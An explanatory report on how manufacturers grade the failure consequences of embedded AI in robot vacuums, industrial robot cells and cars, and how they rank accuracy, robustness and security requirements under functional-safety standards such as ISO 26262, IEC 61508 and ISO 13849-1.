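# Setting security, accuracy and robustness requirements for embedded AI by consequence of failure

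## Embedded AI and the ways it can fail

Embedded AI is machine learning that runs inside a product. A trained model, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, runs on the device's own processor, and its output changes what the device does. The result of a failure can range from a dirty carpet to a death. Manufacturers and regulators therefore set stricter requirements for products whose failure could do more harm. These requirements cover how often the model is right, how well it works in poor conditions and how hard it is to attack.

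Three products cover most of that range. A robot vacuum uses a camera to steer around furniture, cables and pets. A camera over a robot cell, the marked-off area where an industrial robot works, stops the robot when a person comes near. A car's road-scene detector picks out vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images and passes their positions to the software that brakes and steers.

### How a device differs from a data centre

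The smallest embedded models run on microcontrollers, single chips that combine a modest processor with very little memory. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) puts their working memory at a few kilobytes to several hundred kilobytes, their permanent storage at often under one megabyte, and their power use at milliwatts or less. A model with one million parameters, at four bytes each, needs four megabytes, so engineers must shrink it to fit, for instance by quantisation (storing each number with fewer bits). *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) includes more powerful hardware in the wider family, such as embedded graphics processors and dedicated accelerators, and a car's detector belongs in this group. Even then, the designer fixes the hardware, and the owner cannot add capacity when the load grows.

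An embedded model also has to produce its output on time. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* gives a delay of under 10 milliseconds for processing near the sensor, compared with about 100 milliseconds for processing elsewhere. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a correct output can come too late to be useful. The output also has physical effects. In a robot cell, for example, a bad output sets a steel arm moving.

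Strangers can reach an embedded device more easily than a server in a locked data centre. Anyone can buy a robot vacuum and take it apart, and a passer-by can change what a car's camera sees by putting a sticker on a road sign. Embedded products also stay in service for years, often without maintenance. Lenses get scratched and new kinds of vehicle appear on the road, but the model still reflects the images its developers collected before launch.

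### Accuracy, robustness and security

Accuracy is how often the model is right under the conditions its makers specified. Robustness is how well that performance holds when inputs or conditions vary, degrade or are unusual. Security is resistance to people who try to misuse, alter or take over the device, its model or its data.

| | Robot vacuum | Robot-cell camera | Car's road-scene detector |
|---|---|---|---|
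| Accuracy | Recognises a cable on a well-lit floor | Reports a worker standing in normal factory light | Finds a pedestrian crossing the road by day |
| Robustness | Still recognises the cable at dusk, with dust on the lens | Still reports the worker in glare, or when he crouches | Still finds the pedestrian in rain or against low sun |
| Security | Keeps an intruder on the home network away from the camera and the steering | Keeps an outsider with a laptop from replacing the model | Keeps a forged update or a crafted sticker from changing what the detector reports |

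High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) paired a standard object detector with a filter that rejects images on which the detector seems unreliable. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the ordinary photographs that the filter accepted, but only 71.4% of those in bad-weather images accepted at the same threshold. Both figures exclude people in rejected images, so they leave out some of the detector's hardest cases.

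The EU's AI Act lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the Act as dividing the last two by intent, with robustness covering unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity covering deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to inputs altered to fool a model, but Nolte and colleagues place most of that under cybersecurity. The legal division makes practical sense. Mud or a sticker on a sign might produce nearly the same image, but an engineer can estimate how often mud will appear, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it.

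Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act's duties here apply to whole systems, while researchers mostly study models. The difference matters in a robot cell, where a model may fail to detect a worker in one frame but the system may still stop the robot on the next frame.

### Four sources of failure

Suppose a worker steps into the robot cell and the robot keeps moving because the camera system did not report a person. The log shows an ordinary image and output. The chapter *Robust AI* stresses that machine-learning systems often fail silently, whereas conventional software often fails with a crash or an error message. Four quite different causes could explain this failure.

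The model may not have been good enough. The worker was crouching beside a pallet, the training images contained hardly any crouching workers, and the model returned "no person". This is insufficient performance, in which the output is wrong even though every part works as built. *Robust AI* describes the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 in similar terms, as a failure to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Here the robot cell needs a requirement on the model itself, such as a maximum miss rate for crouching and half-hidden people, with training and test images to match.

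An embedded AI system can also fail because the design or the code around the model is wrong, even if the model itself is sound. For example, a routine that crops each image might cut off the left edge, where a worker is standing. Such faults can take months to cause a failure. In a 2015 directive quoted in *Robust AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of one in an airliner. If the four main generator control units had started up together, all four would go into failsafe mode after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft would lose all its AC power. More training data would not fix such faults. They call for requirements on development, namely a reviewed specification, code inspection, and tests that run for as long as the product will.

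Hardware also fails at random. A cosmic ray or electrical interference flips a bit in the memory that holds the model, or part of the image sensor stops working. For these faults, the requirements are a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour and circuits that detect the fault and stop the robot.

The fourth cause is an attack, such as someone replacing the model over the factory network or wearing a pattern designed to defeat the detector. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, distinguishes inputs that break the running software, such as a buffer overflow, from inputs that make a model compute a wrong output while the software runs normally. Ordinary IT security standards cover buffer overflows, but according to the report, existing standards are insufficient for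 inputs crafted against the model. Defending against attacks therefore requires protected updates, access control and tests of the model against crafted inputs.

A measure against one cause of failure may not protect against another. Two identical cameras with identical models keep the cell guarded when one sensor fails, but both will miss the crouching worker, and an attacker who has the update password can defeat both. The three properties cover only two of the four causes. Accuracy and robustness requirements address insufficient performance, and security requirements address attacks. Software and hardware faults need separate requirements.

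### Hazards, misses and false alarms

How strict these requirements should be depends on the consequences of failure, which safety engineers describe in standard terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original of the Indian edition, takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. In a product, a hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving at full speed with a person within its reach. Severity is how bad the harm would be, however likely it is. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability.

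A safe state is a condition that the product can enter to avoid harm. Standing still is usually a safe state for the robot and the vacuum. The car cannot simply stop, because stopping suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

A detector can fail to report something that is there (a miss, or false negative) or report something that is not (a false alarm, or false positive). In the robot cell, a false alarm interrupts production for a while, but a miss can result in someone losing an arm. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) accordingly sets the safety goal of finding as many dangerous objects as possible, even if this causes some false alarms. False alarms are more dangerous on the road, because a car that brakes for nothing may have another car close behind it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception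 Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a persistent false alarm by the speed the car loses, and a miss by the hardest braking the overlooked object then demands.

### Why a good average does not make a safe product

A model error causes harm only if it puts the product into a hazardous state, and most errors do not. A vehicle's object detector can miss a hundred parked cars on the far side of the street without consequence, but missing one cyclist in the vehicle's own lane could cause a collision. An average error rate counts all these misses equally, regardless of their consequences.

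*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a worked example of a street scene with nine objects around the test car. The detector found five and reported no false objects. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 5/5 or 100%. Its recall, the share of real objects that it found, was 5/9 or 55.6%. Two of the four missed objects were critical for safety, including a cyclist whom the car might have hit. The paper's safety score is designed so that missing the cyclist is enough to reduce it to zero, so the result is little evidence of how often such misses occur. But precision and recall would have been the same if the detector had found the cyclist and missed a harmless object instead.

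Developers usually rank pedestrian detectors by their miss rate on a subset of a public image dataset. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) points out that this subset can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

Pedestrian detectors also miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults, with an average difference between the two miss rates of 20.14%. In a comparison of day and night scenes, the difference grew from 22.45% by day to 25.48% at night. Children's smaller size in the image probably explains part of the difference. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports higher miss rates for people whose legs are hidden and for people who stand with their legs together, as many do while waiting at a crossing.

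An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, and a detector misses 5% of adults and 25% of children, it misses 7% of pedestrians overall, which is close to the rate for adults.

### Functional safety and the trained model

Functional safety is the part of a product's overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. A robot vacuum's soft bumper is not part of functional safety, because it makes the vacuum safer without having to do anything. The robot-cell camera is, because its stop signal is a safety function, which ISO/IEC defines as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Standards assign safety functions integrity levels, which set how rigorously a manufacturer must build each function and how rarely it may fail.

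Before programmable electronics, engineers built safety functions in hardware and worried mostly about random failures, whose rate they could estimate from statistics of wear. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause in the design and will recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. According to the IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, a manufacturer can in general demonstrate a numerical failure target only for random hardware failures, and assessors judge software qualitatively, by the techniques used to specify, design and verify it. Ladkin (2020), in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *What do we know about software reliability?*, wrote that IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure and that the subject is controversial.

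A trained model fits this scheme badly. A rigorous process requires a specification to check the code against, and in machine learning, as the Bureau of Indian Standards edition explains, the choice of training data takes the specification's place. Engineers have no separate written statement to which they could trace a particular behaviour. If the team adds images of crouching workers to reduce one risk, the retrained model may also behave differently towards standing workers, and the team cannot test the two effects in isolation. Even if the team follows the process perfectly, the model will still make errors. A team that writes ordinary code can at least aim for zero defects, but developers of a person detector know that it will miss some people. The factory that installs it needs to know how many, which a certificate of good development practice does not show.

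The numerical methods used for hardware are hard to apply to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software by random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind the failures, and that machine-learning models share these limitations and add more. This is right as a warning about finding causes, but it does not provide the failure rate a factory needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does use a probability of failure. For an emergency braking system that relies on a trained sign detector, it assigns the detector a constant probability of missing the sign in any one image. The detector is deterministic and always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness comes from which images it encounters.

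Multiplying the miss rates for single images can understate the chance of several misses in a row. When a worker hardly moves, successive images of him are nearly identical, so a detector that misses him in one may well miss him in the next two. If the detector misses him in 1% of images, three misses in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance only if the misses were independent. The worst case in the braking example is a consistent failure of this kind across the whole sequence. A failure probability for a trained model is therefore meaningful only with a description of the inputs the model will receive, including how they follow one another.

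## Grading the consequence of a failure

Early in development, before anyone knows how well the model will perform, engineers grade the harm each failure could do. They usually do this in a workshop. Car makers call the process hazard analysis and risk assessment, and other industries follow much the same steps.

### From a function to a level

The team first lists the product's functions, such as automatic emergency braking in a car, and asks how each could go wrong. The brakes might fail to come on, come on when they aren't needed, or come on too late. The danger depends on the situation, so the team pairs each malfunction with one, such as a town street at 50 km/h with a pedestrian crossing ahead. It then rates the harm that could follow, looks up the corresponding level and writes a safety goal, for example that the car shall not hit a pedestrian. The level applies to that goal, and the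 components the goal depends on inherit it.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. To keep the list of cases manageable, they ignore causes at this stage, because a bit flip and a misclassified image can both make the car brake unnecessarily. They also leave out conditions, such as rain, that make a failure more likely without changing its consequences.

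Some hazards need no safety requirement. In an illustrative calculation, Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours of traffic-jam driving. Even if the car never reacted, severe injuries would occur at a rate of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept. In another example, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that the planned sensors seem unable to achieve, so the team drops the feature from the product.

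### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, analysts rate each combination of a malfunction and a situation on three scales. Severity is the harm to people in the car and to others on the road. Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, regardless of how often the function fails. Controllability is how likely the driver or someone else at risk is to avoid the harm.

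| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% to 99% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
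| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or "QM" for quality management, which means that ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, reproduce the full table:

| | S1 C1 | S1 C2 | S1 C3 | S2 C1 | S2 C2 | S2 C3 | S3 C1 | S3 C2 | S3 C3 |
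|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E1** | QM | QM | QM | QM | QM | QM | QM | QM | A |
| **E2** | QM | QM | QM | QM | QM | A | QM | A | B |
| **E3** | QM | QM | A | QM | A | B | A | B | C |
| **E4** | QM | A | B | A | B | C | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Cases with a lower sum, or with a zero for any class number, get no ASIL. Changing any one class number by one therefore moves the result by one level.

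*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ratings. Losing both rear lights is ASIL A, losing the brake lights is ASIL B, and an airbag that goes off by itself is ASIL D. Higher levels require more rigorous development. The standard recommends fault injection tests, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults, at ASIL A to C, and highly recommends them at D.

An ASIL covers faults in hardware and software. Car makers address insufficient performance with a companion standard, ISO 21448, in which the ASIL letters matter less. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) identifies the hazards in the same way but does not use the ASIL. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) keeps the three ratings and adds acceptance criteria, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class.

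Werling and colleagues show how the two standards cover different hazards in a lane-keeping system. Extreme steering torque that throws the car out of its lane is uncontrollable and requires an ASIL D safeguard, which can be a simple limit on steering force. If the car leaves the lane more gently, the driver can usually correct it, so this hazard is normally rated QM. The maker can still set a target under ISO 21448, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests.

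### Levels for industry, machinery and appliances

IEC 61508, the general standard, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on how much the safety function must reduce the risk to make it tolerable. Suppose a hazard would kill someone every two years without protection, and the tolerable rate is one death in 10,000 years. The safety function must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most one in 5,000 of the occasions when it has to act, which corresponds to SIL 3. For functions that have to act more than once a year, the standard sets the limit in dangerous failures per hour instead.

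Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1, which has performance levels (PLs) from a to e. Its risk graph starts at PL a. The level rises by two steps if the injury would be serious, meaning irreversible or fatal, rather than slight. It rises by one step if people are exposed often or for long, rather than seldom and briefly, and by one step if they can hardly ever avoid the harm.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
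|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – |

The upper limit for PL d, one dangerous failure in a million hours, corresponds to about 114 years of continuous running.

IEC 60730 covers automatic controls in household appliances and sorts their functions into three classes. Safety does not depend on Class A functions, such as room thermostats. Class B functions, such as the door lock on a washing machine, prevent the appliance from becoming unsafe. Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions, and include the burner control in a gas boiler.

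| Scheme | Levels | What analysts count besides severity | Hourly failure rate attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | QM, ASIL A to D | How often the situation occurs; whether the driver or others can avoid harm | For random hardware failures only |
| IEC 61508 (general industry) | SIL 1 to 4 | How often people are exposed; whether they can avoid harm; how often the event would occur without the safety function | Yes |
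| ISO 13849-1 (machinery) | PL a to e | How often and how long people are exposed; whether they can avoid harm | Yes |
| IEC 60730 (appliance controls) | Class A to C | Whether the appliance relies on the function for safety | No |

### One missed person in three products

Suppose a robot vacuum, a robot-cell camera and a car all use the same person detector, and it misses someone.

If a robot vacuum's camera fails to detect a foot, the vacuum rolls into it. The vacuum is light and slow and has a soft bumper, so nobody relies on the camera to prevent injury, and the camera's function is Class A. If the manufacturer relied on the camera to keep the vacuum from tripping people at the top of a staircase, the function would be Class B because it would prevent an unsafe state.

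In the robot cell, a failure leaves the arm moving at full speed towards a worker. The injury could be irreversible, and the worker has little chance of avoiding it. If workers enter every ten minutes to fetch parts, exposure is frequent and the stop function needs PL e. If someone enters only once a shift to clear a jam, PL d is enough. Slowing the arm enough for a worker to step aside lowers the requirement by one more level, so the factory can choose between a better camera system and a slower robot.

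Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h has severity S3. Many people drive in town among pedestrians on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. Controllability is C1 if an attentive driver can brake in time, which gives ASIL B, but C3 if nobody is watching the road, which gives ASIL D.

A supplier who sells this detector to all three manufacturers cannot grade it alone, because the grade depends on what each product does with the output and on who else could prevent the harm.

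### Missed braking and false braking

The detector can also make a car brake for a person who is not there. When a driver is responsible for the car, this failure may deserve a higher grade than missing a real person, because the driver can brake if the system does not, but can hardly undo a sudden full stop.

The hazard analysis for SMIRK, a research prototype of pedestrian emergency braking, supports this order. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) rates a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also highly controllable, since the driver can brake. It rates false braking as high in severity, and such braking can be fatal and the driver cannot counteract it. An earlier paper on the prototype, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), concludes that the main hazards come from false braking, which could cause rear-end collisions.

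Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, assigned ASILs, but only to missed braking. They disabled emergency braking in a simulated car, ran twelve scenarios with another car ahead, and rated the results by fixed rules. An impact at a relative speed of 36 km/h or more was rated S3 for severity, four seconds or more before the collision was rated C1 for controllability, and exposure was always E4. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B. One, in which the car ahead braked hard from only 12 metres away, was rated ASIL D. They regarded following that closely as misuse by the driver, and gave the safety goal ASIL B.

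That controllability rating looks too lenient. In the seven scenarios, the driver relies on the system and does not watch the car ahead, and four seconds help only a driver who notices the danger. If controllability were rated C3, the scenarios would be ASIL D.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* rates some kinds of unwanted braking at ASIL C and others at ASIL D, while Sini and Violante rate missed braking at ASIL B. These ratings fit the expected order, but they come from separate analyses with different assumptions. The only direct comparison in these sources comes from one prototype.

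Missing a pedestrian can get a stricter rating than false braking when the driver no longer supervises the car. On the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, the driver supervises up to Level 2, and at Level 3 may look away until the car requests a takeover. Suppose analysts rate a collision with a pedestrian S3 and a rear-end collision S2, both with exposure E4. With an attentive driver, a missed pedestrian is rated C1 for controllability and gets ASIL B, while false braking is rated C3 and gets ASIL C. Without an attentive driver, the missed pedestrian also becomes C3 and rises to ASIL D. False braking stays at ASIL C because even an attentive driver could do nothing about it. If analysts rate the rear-end collision S3 instead, both failures get ASIL D in this case.

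Werling and colleagues therefore set safety goals for both hazards in their Level 3 system. An analysis of automated lane centring for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, also assigns some hazards different levels depending on the degree of automation.

### Disagreement between analysts

All these grades rest on judgement. Khastgir and colleagues argue that experts interpret a hazard through their own knowledge and experience, so two teams may rate it differently, and one team may rate it differently a year later. According to Sini and Violante, Khastgir's study found that groups of engineers classified the same safety goals differently and that some changed their minds about earlier ratings. Cost also biases the grades, because a higher ASIL makes development more expensive and, as Khastgir and colleagues observe, the industry is always under pressure to arrive at lower ones.

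Even the definition of controllability varies. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), it includes the system's own ability to prevent the harm. Under ISO 26262, as Werling and colleagues explain, only the reactions of the driver and other road users count. An analyst who gives a driverless car credit for its own evasive manoeuvres could therefore rate a hazard C1 when others would rate it C3.

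The rating also depends on how the situation is described. "Driving in town with pedestrians around" is E4, but "a child running out from behind a parked van" might be E2, and that change alone lowers the rating from ASIL D to ASIL B. ISO 26262 prohibits dividing situations so finely that the level drops inappropriately, but someone still has to judge when a drop is inappropriate.

Defenders of the method can point to evidence that training and clear rules make experts' judgments more consistent. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial cases of unintended drive force. After a calibration phase, two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. However, they were checking existing analyses of a single kind of malfunction, which is easier than writing an analysis from scratch. Khastgir and colleagues gave experts explicit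 rules for severity and controllability and report less variation, but they caution that the rules must either cover every case or be explained well enough to leave no room for interpretation.

Language models do not yet solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5, on the same cases. The best score for assigning the ASIL was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each level equal weight. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they wrongly marked 41.0% of ASIL A to C cases as QM, up from 14.9%.

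### Levels that do not match, and harms that do not count

A level in one standard has no exact equivalent in another. ISO 26262 does not equate ASIL D with SIL 3, although sales literature often does. An illustrative example from Werling and colleagues shows how far apart the two scales can be. A stationary car partly blocks the lane about once every 50 hours, and a crash is certain unless the system reacts. They allow one death per billion hours from this scenario and assume that one crash in ten is fatal. The system may therefore fail to react in at most one in two million encounters, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is the strictest end of SIL 3. Under ISO 26262, the same hazard is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives only ASIL B.

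Defenders of ASILs usually argue that an ASIL was meant only to guide the choice of development methods, not to serve as a failure rate. The team therefore has to derive a tolerable failure rate for a trained detector separately, as Werling and colleagues do.

The scales also omit some harms. If a vacuum sends a stranger pictures of someone in the bathroom, nobody is injured, so the failure would be S0 on the car scale and the camera would stay in Class A under IEC 60730. Safety engineers can reply that injury scales are useful because they measure one thing, and that security analysts have separate impact ratings that include privacy. But pictures can also leak without an attacker, for instance when a software fault uploads them to the wrong account. A manufacturer who grades only injuries and attacks could overlook such leaks, so the list of hazards should include them from the start.

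### One error in a million devices

Analysts grade one product in one situation, but a manufacturer may install the same model in a million cars. Exposure class E1 covers situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. If each of a million drivers meets such a situation once every two years, it occurs about 1,370 times a day across the fleet. The table assigns QM to every E1 hazard except those rated both S3 and C3.

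*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) analyses emergency manoeuvres, which are meant for rare events. Because exposure to these events is so low, the hazards are rated ASIL A or QM, and the paper concludes that these levels cannot be used to determine the safety goals.

Identical errors also cluster in time. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet will average between three and four failures a year. If the cause is worn-out hardware, the failures will be scattered over the year and the fleet. If the cause is a model that does not recognise a new type of scooter, there may be no failures for years and then dozens in the month the scooter goes on sale. A faulty update could cause a similar cluster overnight.

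One reply is that fleet size does not change the risk to any one person. Millions of human drivers make mistakes too, and the sensible comparison is the rate per hour. Werling and colleagues take this approach, requiring the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each level of severity, with an additional safety factor. They can also partly answer the point about clustering, because a single remedy can address an error that many cars share. BMW's framework includes monitoring cars in service and, if necessary, deactivating the system on particular stretches of road.

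The comparison of rates is right about average risk, but it depends on the rate estimated before launch still holding after the scooter arrives. Monitoring helps only after the first failures, and a maker of cheap vacuums may not monitor at all. A team can partly address this in the original workshop by asking, for each hazard, what would happen if every device in the field made the same error in the same week. If the result would be much worse than the grade suggests, the team can release the model to a few thousand devices first.

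In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues propose adapting hazard analysis for automated driving around numerical risk limits. Numerical limits have a practical advantage because a manufacturer can multiply an hourly limit by the hours its fleet will drive to get a limit for the whole fleet, which it can't do with a rating such as ASIL B.

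## Which property comes first in consumer, industrial and vehicle products

Whether accuracy, robustness or security comes first depends on what a function does and on the worst harm it could credibly cause. A grade such as PL d or ASIL B indicates how much care the function needs, but not which of the three properties that care should go to. People commonly expect security and privacy to matter most in household products, dependable stopping in factories, and everything at once in cars. This is roughly right for the three example products but fails for others, whose functions and worst harms differ.

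### Tracing three paths to harm

A team can rank accuracy, robustness and security for each function by tracing three paths to harm. Accuracy concerns errors the model makes in expected conditions, robustness concerns errors it makes in unusual conditions such as glare, and security concerns people inducing errors or taking over the device.

For each path, the team writes down the worst credible harm and estimates how often it would occur given existing protections, such as a soft bumper or an attentive driver. The path with the greatest remaining risk gets the strictest requirement and the most evidence, but the other two still get requirements.

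As an example with invented numbers, suppose a worker enters the robot cell every ten minutes during 2,000 working hours a year, or 12,000 times a year. In 1% of these entries, he is crouching or the light is bad. If the system fails to stop the robot on one in 100,000 ordinary entries and one in 100 unusual ones, it will fail about 0.12 times a year in ordinary conditions and 1.2 times a year in unusual conditions.

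An attack can do more damage per event because its effect lasts. If an intruder disables the camera for an eight-hour shift, 48 entries go unguarded. One such attack every 1,000 years would average 0.048 unguarded entries a year. Nobody knows the rate of attacks that precisely, but the team can calculate what rate would change the order of priority. Attacks would have to succeed once every 40 years to cause as many failures as crouching and bad light. That seems unlikely for a cell with no network connection but is quite possible for a camera that accepts remote updates from anyone with a shared password.

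All three paths lead to the same harm, a crushed worker, so the team ranks them by frequency, which puts robustness first. If better training images cut the failures in unusual conditions to one in 10,000 entries, that path would cause 0.012 failures a year and ordinary errors would become the largest risk. The team therefore has to repeat the ranking after each major change to the product.

### The three example products

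| | Ordinary error in expected conditions | Error in unusual conditions | Induced error or takeover | Strictest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Bumps a foot or tangles in a cable: slight harm, fairly often | The same at dusk or with a dusty lens: slight harm, more often | A stranger watches people at home: serious loss of privacy, possibly in thousands of homes | Security |
| Robot-cell camera | The arm hits a standing worker: irreversible injury, rare | The arm hits a crouching worker: irreversible injury, less rare | An intruder disables the stop: irreversible injury, rare if the cell is isolated | Robustness, with hardware that stops the robot dependably |
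| Car's road-scene detector | The car hits a pedestrian by day: death, rare on any one trip | The car hits a pedestrian in rain or low sun: death, more likely on such a trip | A forged update blinds many cars: many deaths, likelihood unknown | A high minimum on all three |

These ratings are judgements, and the evidence is strongest for the vacuum. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he extracted the security token that proved he owned his vacuum. DJI's servers then gave him owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. According to a post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally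 gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the flaw also gave control of the vacuums' movements.

Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. In other incidents, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, looked through the cameras, shouted racial slurs at the owners and chased their pets, according to Android Authority, which cited a report by ABC News in Australia.

The DJI flaw was in the servers, so a more accurate or robust model would have made no difference. Putting security first for a vacuum therefore means devoting much of the effort to accounts, apps and servers. The device itself needs protection too. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes weaknesses that attackers could use to send malicious updates to several Ecovacs products. Such an update could replace the trained model along with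 the rest of the device's software.

One kind of privacy harm falls outside all three paths and requires neither a failure nor an attack. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) relays a report that Ecovacs collects photos and audio from its vacuums as training data. The company's privacy policy allows it to keep recordings and photos that users have deleted in the app. A team that traces only errors and attacks would miss this harm, so the team should also ask what the product does with people's data when it works as planned.

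A robot cell can clearly cause severe injury or death. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured operators during robot-related work, 355 of them in manufacturing. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites US injury data in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 death in which an industrial robot trapped an operator with 15 years' experience in die-casting against a steel safety bar. These sources cover industrial robots generally and give no failure rate for AI cameras, so the case for putting robustness first rests mainly on reasoning about how people behave in factories, where they crouch, carry boxes and wear clothes the training images may not include.

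Factories have a reason to want AI for detecting people despite the risk. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. PROTECT, a system from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, combines a trained detector with a rule-based one. It is meant to recognise people even in difficult conditions or when the model has not been trained on their appearance, and to adjust the robot's speed by zone.

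To stop dependably, a robot also needs hardware that rarely breaks. The maker of the SR-1, a robot for use without fences, reports that its safety system reaches PL d with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 660 years of continuous running (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Such a figure covers only random hardware faults, so a cell that relies on an AI camera also needs a miss rate for the camera.

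The factory can also add a sensor that fails in different conditions than the camera. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* reports on a sensor certified to SIL 2 and PL d. It uses sound, so glare would not affect it, and it could compensate when glare weakens the camera.

### Why a car needs all three

A low requirement for accuracy, robustness or security would be hard to defend for the car's detector. A failure in any of the three can cause a death on the road, so they cannot be ranked by severity. They cannot be ranked by likelihood either, because accuracy matters in the ordinary conditions that make up most driving, robustness matters in rain and low sun, which are common, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely attacks are.

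Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* that safety depends on how a system handles the unknown as well as on how it performs on known data. Their white paper, from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, distinguishes robustness from resilience. A resilient system avoids complete failure when a disturbance is too large for the model, for instance by switching to a backup controller.

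Their example is a small neural network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a position sensor. They simulated how errors in the angle affect the motor's speed and chose a tolerance of ±3 degrees. They then disturbed the inputs and required at least 95% of the estimates to stay within that tolerance. The network met this requirement with random noise, inputs scaled up or down by 5%, brief dropouts and inputs that froze for a few time steps, but a constant offset, such as a drifting sensor might produce, could make it fail.

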